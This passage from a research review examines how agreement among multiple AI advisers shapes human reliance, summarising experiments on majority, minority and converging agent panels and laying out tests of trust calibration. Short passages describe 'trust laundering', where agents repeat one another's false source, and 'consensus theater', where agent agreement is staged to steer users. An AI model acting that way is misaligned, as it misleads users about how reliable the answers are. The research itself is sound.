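The benchmark is too high, because the trees learned from the same 500 cases and their errors were probably correlated. The Income results allow a rough check. When participants disagreed with a unanimous panel of five, they switched 88% of the time, and their final answers were right 56% of the time. Even if every refusal to switch was a mistake, the panel was right in at most 68% of these disagreements (56% + 12%), compared with the benchmark of 97% for independent errors.

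The 68% is imprecise, because few participants can have disagreed with a unanimous panel often. But it suggests that people treated agreement among five advisers as much stronger evidence than it was. Tsuchiya and Baba mean this when they say that consensus fostered overreliance. In the other two tasks, unanimous advice improved accuracy, because the panels were usually right when they agreed and participants' initial answers had more mistakes to correct.

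Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign how the votes split. Each participant saw whatever the sampled trees predicted, so the cases with unanimous advice were probably also easier, and their explanations may have pointed to more convincing details. To establish that unanimity itself changed people's decisions, an experimenter would have to show the same case to different people with different votes.

### Faces, names and a friendlier tone

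The 88 additional participants saw the same kind of three-adviser panel, but with face photographs, human names and a conversational style. A separate check confirmed that people found these advisers more human-like, but accuracy and every measure of reliance were about the same as with the plain panels, with no significant differences.

The questionnaire answers differed in two ways. In the Income task, people with human-like advisers felt more strongly that they had made the decision themselves (3.87 out of 6, compared with 3.14). In the Dating task, they expected more help from the AI in completing tasks with less effort (4.19 compared with 3.30). The experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect on reliance. Still, it suggests that adding names and faces to a panel is unlikely to change users' behavior much.

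### Three agents that argue back

In Lee and Lee's experiment, 127 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States each discussed two statements in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents, which took sides. One statement was factual, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other concerned values, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, at the start and after each of four rounds of messages.

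The program assigned the agents their positions after reading the participant's first opinion. In the majority condition, all three agents argued against the participant in every round. In the minority condition, one agent argued against the participant and two argued for them. The third condition, which Lee and Lee call diffusion, began like the minority condition, but one supporting agent changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth, so all three opposed the participant by the end.

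On value statements, the three conditions produced about the same small changes. On factual statements they differed clearly. Lee and Lee's statistical model implies these average changes between the first rating and the last:

| Condition | Size of opinion change | Net change towards the opposing side | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 39 points | 16 points | 22 points |
| Minority | 28 points | 14 points | 14 points |
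| Gradual convergence | 24 points | 8 points | 28 points |

The size of the change ignores its direction, so moving 30 points towards the agents and moving 30 points away from them both count as 30. On this measure, the majority condition had the strongest effect. Lee and Lee report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations. The majority condition exceeded gradual convergence by 0.68 to 1.06 across the four rounds and the minority condition by 0.67 and 0.75 in the last two, all medium to large effects.

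The differences in net movement are too uncertain to interpret. In the majority condition, where three agents agreed, 24 of the 41 people moved in both directions, while only 10 moved steadily towards the agents and 7 steadily strengthened their original opinion. At some point, 46% of this group crossed from one side of the scale to the other, compared with 26% in the minority condition and 37% with gradual convergence, but these differences were not significant either.

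Lee and Lee measured how far participants' views moved, but not whether those views were accurate. The agents opposed whatever the participant believed, so they argued for a falsehood whenever the participant was right. A participant who moved away from the agents' position may have been making good use of what they already knew.

Participants' accounts did not match their behaviour. People in the three conditions reported similar amounts of yielding to pressure and of real changes of mind. They also rated the agents in the majority condition lower on trust, even though those agents had changed opinions the most. Two of the three agents in the minority condition took the participant's side, and Lee and Lee averaged the ratings of the two sides, so this result does not show that dissent earns trust. Participants rated the dissenting agent slightly lower than the other two, but the difference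 was not significant.

### Watching advisers change sides

In the gradual convergence condition, participants changed their opinions least and gained the most confidence. By the last round, their confidence had risen significantly more than in the minority condition (g = 0.77), but not significantly more than in the majority condition.

Some participants treated each adviser's change of side as new evidence. One said, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." This is reasonable if the adviser switched because of a better argument. An adviser that switched sides seems to have weighed both positions, so its support can be more persuasive than that of one that held the view all along.

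The same event made other participants suspicious. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that some people saw unexplained switches as a sign that the agents were jumping on a bandwagon or following a script, and then resisted. One participant in the longer paper found a sudden switch confusing and "aligned publicly but wasn't fully convinced".

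The participants who suspected a script were right, because the program had replaced the agents' instructions at fixed points. Which of the two reactions a participant had seems to have depended on whether they could see a reason for the switch. Participants also judged whether the agents listened to them, made coherent and checkable arguments, and seemed independent. In the conditions with supporting agents, some participants dismissed those agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously.

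The rise in confidence is harder to explain than these comments suggest. Participants rated their confidence in whatever opinion they held at the time, and many had not adopted the agents' view. Of the 43 people who watched the agents converge on a factual statement, eight moved steadily towards the opposing side, eight steadily strengthened their original opinion, and 27 moved in both directions. Some of the increase may therefore have come from people who saw the opposition grow and decided they were still right.

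The full results support a weaker claim than the shorter paper's statement that the majority condition raised confidence quickly and strongly. In the middle rounds, confidence changed more in the majority condition than in the minority condition (g = 0.80 and 0.67), but those changes include falls as well as rises, and the average rise did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of how the agents came to agree from the effect of how much opposing argument participants read. If each agent spoke once a round, participants in the majority condition read twelve opposing messages, while those who watched the agents converge read seven. That difference alone could explain much of the gap in opinion change.

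### When there is no right answer

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), each participant talked with one, three or five agents about whether self-driving cars should be allowed on roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. Each of the three groups had about 30 people. (The paper gives the total as both 93 and 94.) To keep the amount of argument constant, every group read the same prepared arguments in the same order, whether one agent presented them all or several took turns. The agents took the participant's side on one question and opposed it on the other.

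When three agents disagreed with a participant, they shifted the participant's opinion towards their side by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. When a single agent made the same arguments, opinions moved 0.16 points the other way, so the number of agents seems to have made the difference. However, the effect appeared for video games but not for self-driving cars, and five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one.

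Song and colleagues suggest that some people resisted because five opposing agents felt like an attack on their freedom to decide. They did not measure this resistance, and a nonsignificant result in such a small group does not show that five agents persuade less than three.

Participants reported more pressure from larger groups. For self-driving cars, agreement with statements such as "I felt that I had to agree" averaged 3.13 on a seven-point scale with one agent and 3.83 with five. For video games, the averages were 2.92 and 3.72. In written answers, one person in the single-agent group mentioned pressure, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique. The design encouraged such feelings, because a host agent pointed out when the others all agreed. The five-agent group was about seven years younger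 on average than the other groups, and its younger members reported more pressure, so age may account for part of the difference.

By contrast, people did not report that larger groups influenced them more as sources of information. Similar shares found opposing arguments accurate and convincing, at 32% with one agent, 27% with three and 36% with five. Song and colleagues conclude that people do not treat agreement among AI agents as a sign of reliability, perhaps because they assume that all the agents draw on the same system.

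This conclusion rests on a null result from small groups and on a questionnaire that does not quite measure the right thing. A person could agree with one of its items, "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", for either reason. The topics also matter, because nobody can look up whether self-driving cars should be allowed, so agreement is weaker evidence on that question than on a person's income.

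Tsuchiya and Baba present their results as a counterexample. Some of their participants said they had taken the majority as a sign of the right answer, and one explained a change of opinion as "thinking in terms of majority voting". Lee and Lee's experiment is consistent with this, since its three conditions produced different results only on factual statements. It does not contradict the shift that Song and colleagues found on social issues, because Lee and Lee always used three agents and never compared a group with a single agent.

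### Evidence or social pressure?

Tsuchiya and Baba believe that both reasons were at work in their experiment, but their evidence for social pressure is weak. They point out that people relied on the AI most in the Income task, where they were most likely to regard it as knowledgeable, but sensible use of evidence would produce the same result. They add that accuracy would have risen steadily with panel size if people were simply counting votes, and it did not. But people who count votes and still give some weight to their own judgement would also be less accurate than the majority.

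The paper's most direct evidence is the correlations between questionnaire answers and how often people switched. In the Recidivism task with five advisers, people who felt more pressure from the AI switched more (r = 0.42). People who thought the AI was more intelligent than themselves also switched more in two conditions. One of these was in the Income task, but the paper's text and table disagree about which condition it was. The text says three advisers, while the table lists correlations of 0.48 for five advisers and −0.08 for three. Only three of the 18 correlations in that part of the study were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

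Participants also rated pressure low, between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6 in every group, and the ratings did not rise significantly with the number of advisers. These ratings and the small effect of faces and names suggest that most people followed these panels because they thought the panels were right. Pressure probably matters more in a group chat, where agents take turns addressing the user and comment on who agrees with whom.

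In *Does More Advice Help?*, a second opinion presented as another AI's did not protect people from wrong advice when it mostly agreed with the first. This result fits both explanations, since the second opinion may have added little information or given people no ally in disagreeing. Tsuchiya and Baba note that studies of this kind examine how a second opinion changes reliance on the first and do not address conformity directly.

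A better test would assign the vote at random, keep the question and the reasons the same, and then change one thing for which the two explanations predict different results:

| Change to the experiment | If people use agreement as evidence | If people feel social pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that all five answers come from copies of one model | They follow the majority less | They follow it about as much |
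| Keep the final answer hidden from the agents | They follow it about as much | They follow it less |
| Report "4 of 5" as a figure instead of showing five characters in a chat | They follow it about as much | They follow it less |
| Show the panel's past accuracy and pay for right answers | They follow good panels more and bad ones less | Their behaviour changes little |
| Ask again a day later without the agents | They keep the new answer | Many return to their first answer |

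Removing the characters and the group chat from the design can help if people feel pressured, but it will do little if they are using agreement as evidence. In that case, users need to know how strong that evidence is.

### Copies that look like independent support

Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when the advisers share a source. If five advisers are exact copies of one that is right 70% of the time, the user will always see "5 of 5" agree, but their answer will still be right only 70% of the time.

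None of the panels in these experiments had fully independent members. Tsuchiya and Baba's trees learned from the same cases, Lee and Lee's agents all ran on GPT-4o, and Song and colleagues' agents each used part of a single list of arguments. Some participants noticed, including one in Lee and Lee's study who thought that the agents' agreement "looked coordinated or scripted". But the agents' separate names and turns in the conversation did little to help people work out how many independent sources there were.

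Agents can also copy one another during a conversation. For example, one agent introduces a plausible but false source, a second cites it, and a third agrees with both. In their shorter paper, Lee and Lee call this "trust laundering", because people come to trust a claim that several agents have repeated, even though none of the agents has added evidence.

In the drug case, suppose that the three advisers who answered "yes" all relied on the same web page, while the two who answered "no" worked independently. The three "yes" answers should then count as one vote, which turns a 3 to 2 majority for "yes" into a 2 to 1 majority for "no". If each source is right 70% of the time, the user should go from 70% confidence in "yes" to 70% confidence in "no", even though the advisers' answers are the same.

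Lee and Lee propose several ways to help users judge whether agents agree independently. An interface could show whether the agents share tools, memory or search results, and mark evidence that several of them have reused. An agent that changes sides could briefly record why. The system could also forbid agents to change their answers merely because others disagree, and require outside evidence instead. When opinions converge quickly, it could ask the user to pause and explain their decision, or delay showing how many agents agree. These last two steps take the user more time, so Lee and Lee would reserve the more demanding measures for high-stakes decisions. Their experiment did not test any of these proposals.

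The experiments varied some cues related to the advisers' independence. *Does More Advice Help?* varied the stated source of a second opinion, and its results suggest that people respond to where advice comes from. Tsuchiya and Baba used faces and names to make the advisers look like separate individuals, without making them more independent, and reliance stayed about the same.

Other suggestions could make the problem worse. Lee and Lee recommend that agents that agree give different kinds of reasons, such as figures from one and examples from another, so that their agreement seems less artificial. Song and colleagues suggest giving agents varied backgrounds and ways of speaking, so that people find them more informative and trustworthy. These differences help users recognize agents that really do use different sources, but if the agents are copies of one model, they hide the similarity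 that made some participants rightly suspicious.

For the drug question, a note above the answers could read, "Three answers say yes, but all three rely on the same web page." The program can write this note without judging which answer is right, as long as it records which model wrote each answer and which pages that model used. It cannot detect a false claim that different models learned from the same training text, so even answers without a shared page may be less independent than they look.

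## Testing whether users' trust matches the system's reliability

Telling users that several answers share a source should make them more careful, but designers need to test whether it does. They also need to test how users respond to a vote count, a synthesis or a full list of answers. These tests need to record what users decide as well as what they think of the system.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

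Trust ratings alone cannot show which of two displays is better. Suppose users give one display an average trust rating of 4.2 out of 5 and another 3.5. The higher rating may be deserved if the panel of models is right 95% of the time, but it may reflect too much trust if the panel is right 60% of the time.

People can judge answers less accurately when they rate the accompanying explanation as helpful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were right. Some participants also saw the model's full reasoning. When they rated that reasoning as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People may call reasoning helpful because they already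 believe the answer, so this does not prove that the reasoning they rate as helpful causes mistakes. But a designer who chose the display with the best ratings could easily choose one that leaves users less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Masłowski and Chudziak describe their trust ratings as "calibrated trust" and use them to measure how useful a report is for making decisions. Testing calibration requires comparing users' trust with how often the system is right, and two rated reports are too few to establish that. Lee and Lee warn of "consensus theater", in which a company stages agreement between agents to steer its users. If this raised users' trust, their questionnaire scores would improve even though the system was no more reliable.

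### One panel, five outputs

A direct test starts with several hundred yes-or-no questions that have known answers. The designer puts each question to the same five advisers, saves their answers and prepares five outputs from them. For the drug question, these might be:

| Output | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Bare vote | "Yes." |
| Vote with count | "Yes. Three of five advisers said yes." |
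| Synthesis | A paragraph that combines the five answers |
| Post-debate consensus | "After discussion, all five advisers say yes." |
| All answers | The five original texts, in random order |

If the outputs are prepared in advance, everyone in a group sees the same text. Kim and colleagues did this. They also attributed every answer to an invented model called Theta, which reduces the influence of people's opinions about real products.

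Each participant should see only one kind of output, because someone who has seen lists of every model's answer knows that a "yes" shown alone can come from a 3 to 2 split, and will read the next one differently. For every question, the participant answers, estimates the probability that the answer is right, sees the output and answers again. They then estimate the probability that their final answer is right and, separately, that the panel's answer is right. A trust questionnaire at the end lets the designer check whether the trust ratings predict any of this behaviour.

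A synthesis or a debate can reverse the majority's answer, so the outputs may differ in accuracy as well as presentation. The designer should therefore analyse the results twice. All the questions together show how well each complete procedure works, while the questions on which every output supports the same answer show the effect of presentation. (A full list has no verdict of its own, so its majority has to serve as one, as in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment.)

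Unlike a bare vote, a synthesis includes reasons, and longer text can itself raise people's confidence. A sixth group should therefore see the full answer of the best single model. If the synthesis does no better than that answer, its benefit over the vote came from having an explanation, and running the other four models was not worth the money.

Participants should know enough to follow the system's answers but not so much that they don't need them. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgement. Such participants suit a general test, but a tool for pharmacists should be tested with pharmacists. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

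### Including enough wrong majorities

If the panel is right on 90% of questions, a participant who answers 20 of them will see only about two wrong majority answers. If their own first answer is right on one of those two, the session provides only one case for measuring RSR, the share of wrong advice that people resist. With so few wrong answers, a participant who accepts every answer is hard to distinguish from one with good judgement. Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by making half of the AI's answers wrong.

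In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AIs and changed their answers more readily when the AIs agreed. In a breakdown of revised answers, the AIs agreed in 55% of cases, and the final answer was right in all of them. Following the AIs was sensible in those cases, but they can't show whether a team would have noticed if the AIs had agreed on a wrong answer.

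The wrong majorities must include unanimous ones, because a random selection of wrong majorities would contain mostly close votes. One solution is to choose equal numbers of right and wrong majorities at each margin of 5 to 0, 4 to 1 and 3 to 2. Unanimous answers in the test are then no more accurate than close ones, so the designer should withhold feedback until the end to keep participants from learning to distrust unanimity. The designer should also weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in normal use. A separate group can answer an ordinary mix of questions to provide the confidence estimates.

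Detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in RSR requires about 400 relevant cases per display, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If each participant sees ten cases where the majority of models is wrong, and their initial answer is right in six of them, the test needs about 67 people per display. In practice it needs more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

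Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each group and showed each person four wrong answers. Participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 46.9% when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. That difference is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues call the two-sided explanation the only one that helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but in their figures a summary of the model's reasoning also improved both, by a smaller amount. The two-sided format is still worth testing with panels, because it resembles an output that keeps the minority's reasons.

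### What researchers have compared so far

No published experiment appears to have compared these five outputs using the same panel's answers. Sasahara and colleagues propose a similar comparison as future work. One group would see individual verdicts, another would also see the vote margin and an estimated confidence, and a third would see a reconciled answer with access to the full panel. The study would measure accuracy, the effort of reconciling the answers, and whether people relied on the answers as much as the vote they saw warranted.

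Existing experiments cover parts of this. Tsuchiya and Baba varied the size of the panel but always showed every answer. Taudien and colleagues compared a combined prediction with and without the individual predictions behind it, and Swoopes and colleagues compared one answer with ten. Masłowski and Chudziak compared a synthesis with a report of disagreement, but collected only ratings.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological topic, both before and after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Other participants questioned a single copy that defended one statement, right or wrong, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because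 the debaters never reached a consensus, the result is better evidence for showing people both sides of an argument than for telling them that the models agree.

A significant gain in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. These two groups started ten percentage points apart and, judging by the percentages, had only about 90 and 80 people, so chance could explain the nine-point gap in final accuracy. A designer should compare the displays directly, adjusting for differences in the first answers.

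### Two displays and 100 disagreements

Even a precise test may not identify one best display, because one may lead users to accept more correct advice while another leads them to reject more wrong advice. Suppose the user and the panel first disagree on a set of yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. With display A, users switch to correct advice 80% of the time (RAIR = 0.80) and resist wrong advice 30% of the time (RSR = 0.30). With display B, they switch to correct advice 60% of the time and resist wrong advice 70% of the time.

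If the panel is right in 60 of the cases, display A leads to 0.80 × 60 + 0.30 × 40 = 60 correct decisions, and display B to 0.60 × 60 + 0.70 × 40 = 64. If the panel is right in 80, A leads to 70 and B to 62:

| Panel right in | Display A | Display B | Always following the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| 80 cases | 70 | 62 | 80 |

Which display is better therefore depends on how often the panel is right in the disagreements. If that share is r, A leads to a correct decision with probability 0.3 + 0.5r and B with probability 0.7 − 0.1r. These are equal when r is two thirds, so A is better when r is higher and B when it is lower.

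This share can differ widely from the panel's overall accuracy because it also depends on how often the user is right. Suppose a panel is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent of the user's. When it disagrees with a novice who is right 60% of the time, the panel is right 79% of the time. When it disagrees with an expert who is also right 85% of the time, it is right 50% of the time. The same product might therefore need display A for novices and display B for experts, if both groups respond to the displays as in the example.

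Whenever A beats B in this example, always following the panel beats both. A designer in that position should ask whether users have any information the panel lacks, because if they don't, their judgement only lowers accuracy.

*Knowing About Knowing* calls the share of correct final decisions in such cases "accuracy with initial disagreement". This measure combines RAIR and RSR into the figure that matters most to users, but only about five of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured it.

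### How often users follow the panel, and when

Low accuracy in disagreements can have two causes, which need different remedies. Users may follow the panel too often or too rarely, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate these two causes.

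One benchmark is a hypothetical user who, after disagreeing with the AI, follows it exactly as often as the real user but chooses the best occasions to do so. The reliance loss is the difference between this user and a fully ideal one, and the discrimination loss is the difference between this user and the real one.

With display A and a panel that is right in 60 cases, users follow it in 48 of those cases and in 28 of the 40 in which it is wrong, or 76 times in all. An ideal user who had to follow it 76 times would choose the 60 right cases and 16 wrong ones, and would make 84 correct decisions. Users therefore lose 16 decisions by following too often and another 24 by following in the wrong cases. The same calculation gives:

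| Panel right in | Display | Times users follow | Correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases | A | 76 | 60 | 16 | 24 |
| 60 cases | B | 48 | 64 | 12 | 24 |
| 80 cases | A | 78 | 70 | 2 | 28 |
| 80 cases | B | 54 | 62 | 26 | 12 |

In the third row, users follow the panel 78 times and it is right 80 times, so they don't follow it too often overall, even though an RSR of 0.30 looks like overreliance. Warning them to trust it less would probably do harm. They need help telling its good answers from its bad ones. In the last row, users follow the panel too rarely, so evidence of its past accuracy might be enough to correct this.

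Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law-school admission test. Nearly all of the loss came from participants misjudging which questions to follow the AI on, rather than from the overreliance the original researchers had suspected. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from using their own judgement. Anyone designing such an experiment should check for this gap before recruiting participants.

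The table overstates how much a better display could help, because it assumes that an ideal user could always tell who was right, which is rarely possible. RAIR and RSR have a related weakness: they judge each decision by its outcome. Someone who follows five independent advisers on a rare occasion when all five are wrong has decided sensibly, yet RSR counts the decision as overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead use expected payoffs, which also account for the stakes. If wrongly taking two drugs together does ten times as much harm as correctly taking them does good, the user should accept a "yes" only when its probability of being right exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, a 5 to 0 vote among independent advisers meets that threshold, but a 3 to 2 vote does not.

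Both measures also leave out some disagreements on questions with more than two options. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), participants chose among the common cold, influenza and dengue. If the patient has dengue but the user says cold and the AI says influenza, neither measure counts the disagreement because both answers are wrong.

RAIR and RSR also don't count users who start with the majority's wrong answer and correct it after reading the minority's evidence, as can happen in the drug case. Raees and Papangelis describe a "dominance view" that covers all eight combinations of answers and advice, and in which such a correction counts as "beneficial under-reliance". A designer should publish the counts for all eight combinations so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

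### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The designer should check whether users' confidence is calibrated at each level of agreement among the models. To do this, the designer can group the questions by how the vote split, find how often the panel's answer was right in each group, and subtract that rate from users' average estimate of the chance that the answer was right.

In an invented example, a panel of five votes 5 to 0 on half of the questions, 4 to 1 on 30% and 3 to 2 on 20%:

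| Vote | Panel's answer right | Users' estimate, bare vote | Users' estimate, vote with count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 90% | 78% | 97% |
| 4 to 1 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 78% | 50% |
| All questions | 78% | 78% | 82.5% |

When the three levels are checked separately, the estimates of users who see a bare vote miss by 12 points on average, because these users can't tell a close result from a unanimous one. The average miss is 8.5 points for users who see the count. A designer who looked only at the bottom row would choose the less informative display, because on average the users who see a bare vote are perfectly calibrated and those who see the count are overconfident by 4.5 percentage points.

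Within each level, the designer should also check whether more confident users are right more often. Carro and colleagues found that highly confident judgements after a debate were more reliable. But in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), where the raters were apparently language models, answers given with the least information were less accurate at confidence level 4 than at level 3. With the most information, confidence followed accuracy slightly better, but average confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90, an increase that a single calibration score could hide.

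### Signs that a display misleads people

One sign of misplaced trust is that users' confidence rises with the size of the panel while accuracy barely changes. If advisers share errors on 20% of questions, as in the earlier example, going from five advisers to 13 raises the majority's accuracy only from 78.7% to 80.0%. If users' average confidence rises from 80% to 90%, most of that increase is overconfidence. A designer can easily test for this by adding repeated answers from one model and showing users the larger count.

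The designer should also test whether users trust agreement among copies of one model as much as agreement among independent models. Some participants see "5 of 5" from different models that used separate sources, and others see "5 of 5" from copies of one model, with a label that explains the difference. If both groups switch to the system's answer equally often and report the same confidence, the label has failed. The designer should also test a version without the label, since users cannot be expected to discount copies they do not know about.

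Before recruiting participants, the designer can check whether the system's output omits correct minority answers. For every question on which the majority was wrong and at least one adviser was right, a checker records whether the output includes the right answer and the reason for it. A bare vote always fails this check, a full list of answers and reasons always passes, and a synthesis or debate report may do either. The experiment then measures how often participants who received the minority's reason used it. In the drug case, if the synthesis omits the interaction, the designer has to change how the meta-agent writes. If the interaction comes last in a list and most participants stop reading before they reach it, the designer has to move it earlier.
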